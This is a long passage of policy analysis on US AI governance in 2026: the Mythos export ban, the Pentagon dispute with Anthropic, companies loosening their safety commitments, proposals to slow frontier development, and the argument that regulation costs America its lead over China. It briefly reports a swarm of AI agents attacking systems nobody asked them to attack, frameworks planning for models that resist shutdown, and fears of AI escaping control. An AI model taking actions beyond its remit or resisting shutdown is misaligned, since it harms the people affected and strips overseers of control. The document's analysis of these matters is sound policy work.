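
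The longer-lasting damage may be abroad. The EU had finally negotiated access to Mythos in early June and lost it days later. Some European politicians called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Companies had argued in 2025 that America would win the race if other countries relied on its technology. By cutting off its allies without warning, the administration gave them a reason to avoid relying on American technology.

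### The stalled plan for an industry regulator

Officials considered a more regular system and drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make the most advanced models. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under government supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American stockbrokers. The draft order circulated inside the administration but made no further progress, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

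Such a body could hire experts faster than a federal agency and would give developers the predictable procedure they wanted. It might also let a few large companies write rules that suit them, and its staff might hesitate to stop a release by a company that provides much of its budget. The commitments in the White House Accord, which companies signed with Trump in September, are voluntary.

### Did the companies invite these powers?

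One explanation for the events of 2026 is that the companies' own arguments led to them. Since 2024 they had told officials that AI would decide which countries held power. In 2025 Anthropic asked for export limits on certain models' weights. OpenAI asked the government to use the Defense Production Act to speed up data centres, and Hegseth later threatened to use the same law against Anthropic. Officials who accept that a technology is a strategic asset may reasonably want to control it. The CHIPS Act's limits on production in China came about in much the same way.

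The design of the June ban somewhat supports this view. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so banning foreign users is a strange way to prevent misuse. The ban makes more sense if officials saw Fable as something to keep from rival countries, the way Anthropic wanted them to see chips.

The timing favours another explanation, that officials acted because Mythos could do things earlier models could not. They had heard the companies' national-security arguments for two years but left the companies alone until the spring of 2026. Then Anthropic built a model it considered too dangerous to release widely, and in little more than two months the government produced a draft order, a signed order and an export ban. Kahn reports that Anthropic feared hackers could use Mythos for devastating attacks on critical infrastructure. That would be enough to alarm a security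 agency even if the companies had never mentioned China.

The legal powers that officials used or threatened to use came from laws Congress passed in 1950, 2010 and 2018, not from the companies' language. A ban on foreigners may also have been the only quick measure available, because without broader safety rules, Just Security points out, Commerce may have only private, one-off orders.

Neither explanation fits the February dispute very well. The Pentagon began asking Anthropic to drop its limits in autumn 2025, before Mythos, and the dispute was over who decides how the military uses a product. Officials began making national-security arguments when Anthropic would not sign.

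The industry bears more responsibility for the lack of a proper procedure than for the decision to act. Companies and their allies had spent three years opposing binding rules, and Khan faulted officials who had dismissed the risks and hired none of the experts that a review needs. But the companies do not share the blame equally. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for compulsory tests or licences in 2023 and supported the May order, yet officials restricted their models and not those of Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies, although both men had lobbied against the order.

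### The four questions

Anthropic asked the Pentagon to accept two limits on the use of Claude, then asked judges to cancel the penalty it received for insisting on them. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted Trump to sign the May order, but Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks asked him not to. After 12 June, Anthropic asked for its models back. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair procedure "grounded in technical facts".

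Government officials made most of the security claims in this case, and some were easy to check. Michael's claim that Claude might have back doors did not hold up once the government had to defend it in court. Officials could have shown how serious the Fable jailbreak was, but chose not to. The claim that a voluntary review would endanger the US lead over China was a forecast, and none of the people who lobbied Trump is reported to have estimated the delay it would cause.

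The Pentagon made its request well before it called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials had cleared the company for secret work while both limits were in its terms, and they applied the label only after months of failed negotiation. Sacks was arguing that regulation would help China before Mythos existed, and the model's abilities did not change his conclusion. Anthropic warned about hacking before the government did, so in June officials were partly acting on a danger the company had described to them.

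The government gave each side part of what it wanted: it shortened the review and promised the lobbyists no compulsory licences, but it kept the plan. Ten days after making that promise, the administration sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement. Fear of Mythos and the lack of any other quick legal tool probably explain this better than hostility to the company, though hostility may have made officials more willing to use an order. Anthropic got its models back by promising to cooperate more closely, but the Pentagon still excludes it.

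## Safety commitments and the proposal to slow down

By the time the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its two limits on military use, OpenAI and Google had already loosened their own. These limits were voluntary, so no law stopped the companies from changing them. Several developers also rewrote their safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These revisions help show whether the race argument changed what companies did as well as what they asked for.

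### Rules on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The new version kept the ban on weapons development but dropped the broader one. OpenAI said it wanted simple rules that people could apply anywhere, and that some security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to protect open-source software. It didn't cite China as a reason. The old wording may well have barred harmless projects like the DARPA one, though OpenAI could have written an exception for them.

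Google appealed to international rivalry. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms.

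On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". That is a reason to work with democratic armed forces, but a poor reason to drop the promise about surveillance, which also protected people from democratic governments. Google also had a commercial motive. In December 2022 the Pentagon had picked it as one of four companies to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, and its principles were excluding it from part of that market.

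### What the safety frameworks allow if rivals are careless

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model whose risk remained high after safeguards. In the version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". If it did, it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

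When a dangerous tool is already on the market, one more seller may add little harm. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, and a promise to stay slightly better than that developer only slows the decline in standards.

Anthropic had written such a clause before OpenAI did. In October 2024 it added a footnote to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, saying that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In that case it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google's February 2025 framework recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and Google's own adoption of them might depend on what others did.

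Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its 2023 safety policy. The old policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The new one promised a delay only if Anthropic led the field and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also gave reasons unrelated to competition: the science of testing had not produced clear thresholds, and no company could reach the highest level of security against theft without government help. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

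| Date and company | Earlier promise | Later wording | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, OpenAI | No military use | No use to harm people or develop weapons | Clearer rules, room for defensive work |
| February 2025, Google | No weapons, no surveillance that breaks international norms | Human oversight, respect for international law | Global competition that democracies should lead |
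| February 2025, Google | Safeguards at each danger threshold | Adoption of some may depend on other developers | These safeguards work only if everyone applies them |
| April 2025, OpenAI | No release while risk stays high | Requirements may change if a rival lacks safeguards | Little added harm once a rival has released |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Stop training if safeguards are not ready | Delay if it leads and the risk is significant | Pausing alone would help careless developers |

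Rivalry weakened most of these promises, but usually it was rivalry between companies. The competitors mentioned in the safety frameworks could be in California or in China. Of the five promises, Google's weapons pledge is the only one that a company dropped citing competition between countries. OpenAI said it changed its military rule for the sake of customers and clarity. Some revisions had nothing to do with rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to its usage rules. That September, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, along with plans for models that might resist being shut down.

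### The AI Safety Institute loses a word

The government also moved away from the word "safety". In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed "AI safety" from the goals it set for scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute, and added economic competitiveness. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Critics usually accuse the companies of using national security as a pretext.

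The centre's work changed less than its name. It still tests models for help with hacking and with biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick also told it to study foreign models and resist burdensome foreign rules. He kept its work on dangers that officials could describe as threats to the nation, but removed the word "safety" from its name, which had covered other dangers too.

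### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems might be able to design and train their successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) says Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. The paper also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion days earlier. Amodei published an essay on policy that month, alongside a legislative proposal for testing frontier models.

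Amodei made a more specific appeal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

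He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Now they could learn a great deal, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Banks already work alongside resident supervisors. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
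2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments,** as far as this is possible and the parties can verify compliance.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman and Google DeepMind's Hassabis supported the appeal, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Musk's agreement was surprising because four months earlier he had lobbied Trump against even a voluntary review of new models.

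The proposal is easier to accept than it sounds, because only its first step was binding. Under its February policy, Anthropic would delay development if it led the field and the danger was significant. Amodei now thought the danger was significant, and Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. Yet in September Anthropic committed to evaluators and left the slowdown to an agreement that did not exist.

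### The condition about China

Amodei set a limit on the second step. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argued that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If American developers are nine months ahead, they can delay by at most nine months. If they delay longer, he wrote, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones, and would take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid.

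In most of the cases so far, a company used the race argument to get something, but Amodei used it to limit his own request. He also returned to the position he took in 2023, when he told senators that a lead would give America room to regulate.

Amodei thought a delay of a year or two was necessary. In May Anthropic had described an American lead of 12 to 24 months as the good outcome for 2028, one that depended on tighter controls on chips and distillation. The delay would therefore use up the whole lead Anthropic hoped for, which explains why Amodei wanted export controls and a slowdown together.

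In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making very advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Because he thinks a slowdown at home would not be enough, he wants America to pause its AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. He thinks America should resume only if the talks fail, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

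China would also have to agree, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts it would accept a deal that left it permanently in second place. He thinks America must be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that Amodei's language is also an obstacle, since he called China a "grave danger" while asking it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. That study concerned voters, however, and governments often negotiate with states they denounce.

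Bauschard, who teaches debate, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the military claim more than he argues for it. A country may lead in models and lag in factories, energy or drones, and a lead that lasts only until the next release won't win a war. He also notices that Amodei expects AI to escape human control in one part of the essay and to obey the Chinese government in another. Both could happen, at different times or with different systems, but Amodei needed to explain which danger comes first. Bauschard's most serious worry is that Beijing might respond to the prospect of an overwhelming American lead by acting against Taiwan while it still can.

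Others thought the condition too cautious. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. More computing power means more AI researchers running more experiments at once, and more AI workers in the economy and perhaps the armed forces. These AI researchers and workers matter more as models improve.

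Parrack considers the serious objection that China might pool its computing power when America cannot. If five American companies split America's nine parts equally, each would have 1.8 parts, less than twice the one part that a single Chinese project would have. The American companies would then need to cooperate to keep much of their advantage, and they might find it easier to agree to slow down than to share chips.

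### Trump's reply and the Accord of 29 September

Trump answered within days with the companies' own argument. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he told reporters that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. On 14 September he spoke by telephone to an audience listening to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and called the warnings "a hoax". *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) agreed with the president's instinct.

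David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that rules would protect the leading company from newer rivals. He wrote that developers frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they feared lawsuits if a product caused a damaging cyberattack. Trump asked why industry leaders would request rules that might bankrupt them. The two objections seem to conflict, since Sacks expected the rules to help the leading company and Trump suggested they could ruin it.

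Sacks was right that one company may slow down when it likes. But competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Sacks's argument about commercial interest was stronger. A leading company loses less from a limit on the pace of development than one trying to catch up, and Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares. Karpf was less concerned with Amodei's motives than with his power. He agreed that competition for money made AI more dangerous, so he did not want the industry to police itself.

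The administration was also less hostile to cooperation than Trump's words suggest. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position. But during a state visit that month, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the voluntary commitments of 2023, did not sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: a company's own controls, internal audits, outside audits and its board.

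The 2023 commitments listed steps such as testing models before release, but they were weak on who would check that companies kept their promises. The Accord concentrates on that question, but it has no legal force and includes no slowdown. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it left open the possibility of a later law, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

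Deadlines came later, when the White House announced on 3 December that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

### The proposals of November and December

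OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that the industry agree on limits to AI development. One basis for them could be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). It is calculated as

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)),

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better models score lower, so a limit would be a floor that developers agree not to go below.

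On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea company policy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they looked at AI from commercial, national and human points of view, and accepted that countries see the most capable systems as vital to their security. Even so, they proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wanted limits even on well-behaved systems because something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

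OpenAI had told the White House in March 2025 that state safety rules would help China. It now wanted every frontier developer to accept a ceiling, a much greater restriction than anything in SB 1047. One likely reason is the incident with its own agents. Another is that a shared limit hurts a company less than a rule that binds it alone.

In a second essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. He still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls.

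*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to the objection about China, which is that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed the three chip bills that Congress was considering for its defence bill. He also opposed broad preemption, so that states could go further than the federal law, and said that complying with that law should not protect a company from lawsuits. This last position is hard to reconcile with Sacks's suspicion that Amodei wanted protection from liability.

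Anthropic replied to OpenAI on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for good answers. A company could use this method to build a far more capable system while still respecting the floor on perplexity. By then the two companies were arguing about how to measure a limit rather than whether to have one, though neither had agreed to one.

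### The four questions

The companies loosened their own safety commitments without needing anything from the government. In September 2026, Anthropic asked the government to require embedded evaluators, legalize cooperation between competitors, negotiate with China, and keep the chip controls. OpenAI asked other developers to accept shared limits.

Google's claim that democracies must lead supported military work better than it supported dropping every item on its list. Amodei argued that AI agents might soon do enormous damage, but also that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. An incident that outsiders investigated provides some evidence for the first claim. How much slowing he would accept depends on the size of the second danger, which is a forecast.

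Google was selling to the Pentagon before it dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, so the commercial interest came first. Amodei had worried about both AI and authoritarian states for years before he asked for a slowdown, which he did after the summer's incidents. But by then Anthropic was also ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, so the timing fits a commercial motive too.

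Trump refused a slowdown, citing China, though he already preferred light regulation. He then accepted audits and board oversight, which the companies could adopt without slowing down. Garekar reports that pressure on politicians was growing as the midterm elections approached and public opinion of AI soured. That pressure probably influenced Trump more than Amodei's essay did. By early December the companies had deadlines for hiring auditors but had not agreed with the government or one another on the pace of development.

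## Is the claim that regulation costs the United States its lead correct?

When Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, he relied on the claim OpenAI had made against state laws in 2025, that holding American companies back would cost the country its lead over China. The claim combines four others and needs all of them:

1. The United States has a lead over China that is worth protecting.
2. Safety rules slow American developers enough to shrink it.
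3. China would use the delay to catch up.
4. Releasing models sooner makes the country safer.

If each of these four parts is 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the whole claim is about 41 percent likely (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

The most systematic criticism is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* by Abiri, a law professor at Peking University. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a country's decision to give up safety oversight now in the hope of winning first and writing rules later. Abiri accepts that countries are racing but asks whether deregulation would make them safer. Other critics doubt that China is racing at all.

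### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score and estimates the gap in months. Stanford University's annual AI Index gives the gap as a percentage. Abiri uses the 2025 edition, and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports on the next. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared several ways of measuring the gap.

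| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | American and Chinese models | Chinese models behind by seven months on average, four at least and 14 at most |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Closed and open-weight models | Open models behind by four months on average |
| AI Index, 2025 edition | Votes on chatbots' answers | American lead of 9.3 percent in January 2024, 1.7 percent in February 2025 |
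| AI Index, 2026 edition | The best American and Chinese models | American lead of 2.7 percent |
| SPAR, March 2026 | Three sources of test results | American lead of 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the method |

Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models suggests that China's lag in 2026 was near the short end of the earlier range. This evidence about China is indirect, but Chinese companies make many of the best open models.

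The Stanford percentages appear to show a collapse in the American lead, and Fortune's headline on the 2026 edition said China had "nearly erased" it (Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*). The 2025 figures come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its ratings work like chess ratings, so a model rated d points above another should win a share of the votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). If ratings are around 1,300, a 9.3 percent lead is about 120 points, which gives the American model two votes in three, and a 1.7 percent lead is about 22 points, which gives it 53 votes in 100.

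By early 2025, voters could hardly tell the best models apart. The follower may still not have caught up, because two models that both answer everyday questions well will split the votes even if one is much better at hard problems. Exams also fail to separate two models once both score near the top. Chinese models have almost closed the gap on common tasks but remain several months behind on Epoch AI's broader measure. All these estimates leave out models that developers hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

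The race argument depends on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which none of these estimates provides. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such estimates usually measure how long ago the leader could do what the follower can do now. The time needed to catch up has to be forecast, and it depends on the follower's chips, its staff and how much AI speeds up its research.

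Abiri argues that a lead measured in months is not worth a permanent loss of safety. Knowledge spreads quickly in AI because researchers change jobs, developers publish many of their models, and the cost of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in two years. But according to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. American companies have kept renewing their short lead, which Abiri's argument does not explain.

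Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, doubts that there is a single lead to lose. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the United States and China compete separately over the best models, computing power, global use of their technology, and AI in physical things such as robots and factories. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies control about 10 percent. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web. Kahl expects neither country to win outright and calls the likely result an "asymmetric" bipolarity.

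If Kahl is right, rules for frontier models affect only one of these competitions, and repealing SB 53 would not help the United States build robots. But he wrote in January 2026, before Mythos showed how much a few months' lead might matter in hacking. A lead in models could also produce leads in other fields if AI does more of the research in them.

### What safety rules cost

There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's rules for general-purpose models cost a frontier developer. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at €170,000, or about 4 percent. Those systems include hiring and credit software, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost for frontier models.

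A rough calculation shows how large the costs would have to be to matter. Suppose a company assigns 200 people full time to its safety framework, incident reports and audits, and each costs $500,000 a year:

- The total is 200 × $500,000 = $100 million a year.
- For a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, that is 1 percent.
- To use up 10 percent of that budget, the company would need 2,000 people on this work.
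- Five such companies would together spend $500 million, or about 0.2 percent of the $285.9 billion in American private AI investment that the 2026 AI Index reports.

The staffing figure is an assumption, and probably too high for laws that mostly require companies to publish plans they have already written. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their main requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer at that threshold that needed 20 people would spend $10 million on them, or 2 percent of its revenue.

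Because time matters more than money in a race, the next table compares the delays that governments imposed or proposed in 2026 with the length of the US lead.

| Measure | Longest delay to a release | Share of a seven-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No waiting period | None | None |
| Export directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | 18 days | 8 percent | 15 percent |
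| Voluntary review in the order of 2 June 2026 | 30 days | 14 percent | 25 percent |
| Voluntary review in the May 2026 draft | 90 days | 42 percent | 74 percent |

These shares are upper limits, because a developer can train its next model while it waits to sell the last one. Even so, a 90-day review is a serious delay if the lead is only four months. The state laws that companies fought hardest would cause almost no delay.

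Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often speed companies up. In Britain, a scheme that let financial firms test products under the regulator's supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. The median review time for drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it spent clearing outside data by 58 percent.

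This is the weakest part of the article because none of its evidence shows that an AI company works faster with safety rules than without them. The drug and finance examples compare a slow regulator with a quicker one, and IBM was reporting on its own programme. Abiri also offers a survey of institutional investors as early evidence about AI regulation, but the 57 percent who wanted regulatory clarity were talking about digital assets. Abiri concedes that rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and hurt small banks most. The harm to small banks is a good reason to exempt small developers from AI rules, as SB 53 largely does.

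Companies often point to Europe as proof that regulation holds technology back. Anu Bradford, a law professor whose work Abiri uses, accepts that digital rules burden smaller firms, but attributes most of Europe's lag to other causes, including shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets.

### Whether China would use the delay

China regulates AI more than the race argument implies. Since August 2023, rules for generative AI have required companies to file their algorithms with the government, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Officials had dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft rules, and Reuters took the milder final version as a sign that Beijing wanted to support the industry.

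China's rules did slow some companies. Baidu, a Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months, nearly as long as China's average lag behind America in AI. Abiri cites the delay to show that China is not a "wild west", but the delay also weakens the article's claim that safety rules need not slow anyone. Later approvals took weeks, once companies knew what to submit. The Chinese rules exist largely to protect the Communist Party's control over what people read, so they do not show that Beijing would match American rules on weapons or hacking.

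China's AI+ Initiative, which does not mention AGI, resembles Internet+, a 2015 plan to spread the internet through industry. According to Transformer, the initiative's most urgent aims are economic growth and relief from demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", a less dramatic idea than the American one. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

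Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, used such evidence to make a broader argument in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the story of a contest for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant ways remains one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies "and is being run against each other". He considers the fiction dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling.

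In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also described several Chinese steps on safety, including work on a national AI law since mid-2023 and a body for international cooperation on AI risks that Chinese experts launched in February 2025 with government support.

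Some evidence points the other way. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a trillion-yuan investment announced by Bank of China and a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to America. Chinese leaders deliberate in private, so both sides must infer their aims from speeches, plans and spending. Much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence dates from 2025, and a government may think differently about AI after seeing what Mythos could do.

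The dispute over AGI matters less to the claim about regulation than it seems. Even a Chinese company with no interest in AGI wants better products to sell, so it would catch up if American developers stopped making progress.

The more important question is how much Chinese progress depends on American progress. Copying a leader is easier than going first, and in September 2026 the American security agencies called distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, the core of Chinese companies' strategy. If they are right, delaying the release of an American model also delays Chinese access to its outputs. Officials cannot consistently argue that China depends on copying American models and that holding those models back would leave China's pace unchanged. If China depends on copying only a little, which seems likelier, an American delay would reduce the lead more.

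### Whether faster release makes the country safer

The best reply to the critics is that AI matters militarily. In a paper on AI and statecraft, OpenAI expects AI to speed up scientific discovery and improve planning in contests between states. The bank JPMorganChase warned in a report that hacking ability like that of Mythos "could widen capability asymmetries overnight". A country that falls behind in such abilities could leave its power grid or armed forces exposed.

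But this is an argument for developing strong models and getting them to the armed forces, not for releasing them to the public quickly. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos while most of the public had no access to it. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (Kahl and Mitre) treats adopting AI in national-security organisations as a separate contest from inventing it. The speed of public release matters to the military mainly because sales pay for the next model. An early release also gives criminals and foreign governments the model at the same time as everyone else.

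Abiri examines the value of faster AI development over three periods. In the near term, people can use cheap AI to deceive at scale. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Over the next few years, models may help more people make biological weapons. In the long term, a developer that loses control of a very capable system may not be able to correct the mistake. Abiri concludes that in each period deregulation removes the tools that would limit the damage.

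The near-term example has little to do with the race, because most of the remedies Abiri discusses would regulate social-media platforms. Labelling fake videos would not slow anyone's research. The case on biological weapons is stronger, though Abiri's own evidence that abilities spread within months weakens it. If a Chinese developer releases an equally dangerous model half a year later, American rules will have delayed the danger by only that long. The delay could still be valuable, since defenders can use the time to fix software or screen orders for dangerous DNA.

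*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes two ways that racing may also make war more likely. Governments can count missiles but cannot easily count or measure AI, so two rivals may both expect to win a war. A government that fears an opponent's AI will soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers might also feel pressure to act first in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to nuclear powers, but a government that believes it could would still be dangerous.

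Supporters of racing answer that losing would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, opposes that view but quotes its boldest version, in which "the free world's very survival" depends on reaching superintelligence first. The argument is good if the first country to do so gains a decisive and lasting advantage. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that AI matters greatly but doubts that such an advantage exists. Nobody can test in advance whether it does, but the short leads of recent years count against it.

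Theft is another reason to doubt that speed alone protects the country. A rival that steals a model's weights immediately gets a model that may have cost billions of dollars to build. In 2023, an intruder stole details of OpenAI's internal work, and the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. (Abiri says the leaked model was Llama 3, but Meta published that model openly.) Better security takes time and money, so the government may have to slow companies a little to keep the country's lead.

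The same lead can also give the United States time to be cautious, as Amodei argued in 2023 and again in 2026. Abiri's claim that leads vanish quickly weakens this argument as much as the case for racing, since a country without a lead doesn't have that extra time. But American companies have kept their lead for years, and by Epoch AI's figures it is long enough to allow a month of testing.

### What each premise would support

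The race argument can support opposite policies on regulation, as it did in the dispute over chips. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that at a conference in September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz used the race to argue against regulation and Amodei used it to argue for chip controls. Both sides can use each of the four premises.

| If this is true | It can support less regulation | It can also support more |
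|---|---|---|
| America has a lead worth protecting | Remove rules that slow developers | Chip controls, compulsory protection against theft, testing in the time the lead provides |
| Safety rules slow developers enough to matter | Repeal them or replace state laws with one federal law | Put the same rules on every large developer, so that careful ones do not fall behind |
| China would use the delay | Reject any pause America makes alone | Restrict distillation and negotiate limits that both countries can check |
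| Sooner release makes the country safer | Leave release dates to developers | Give security agencies and defenders access before the public |

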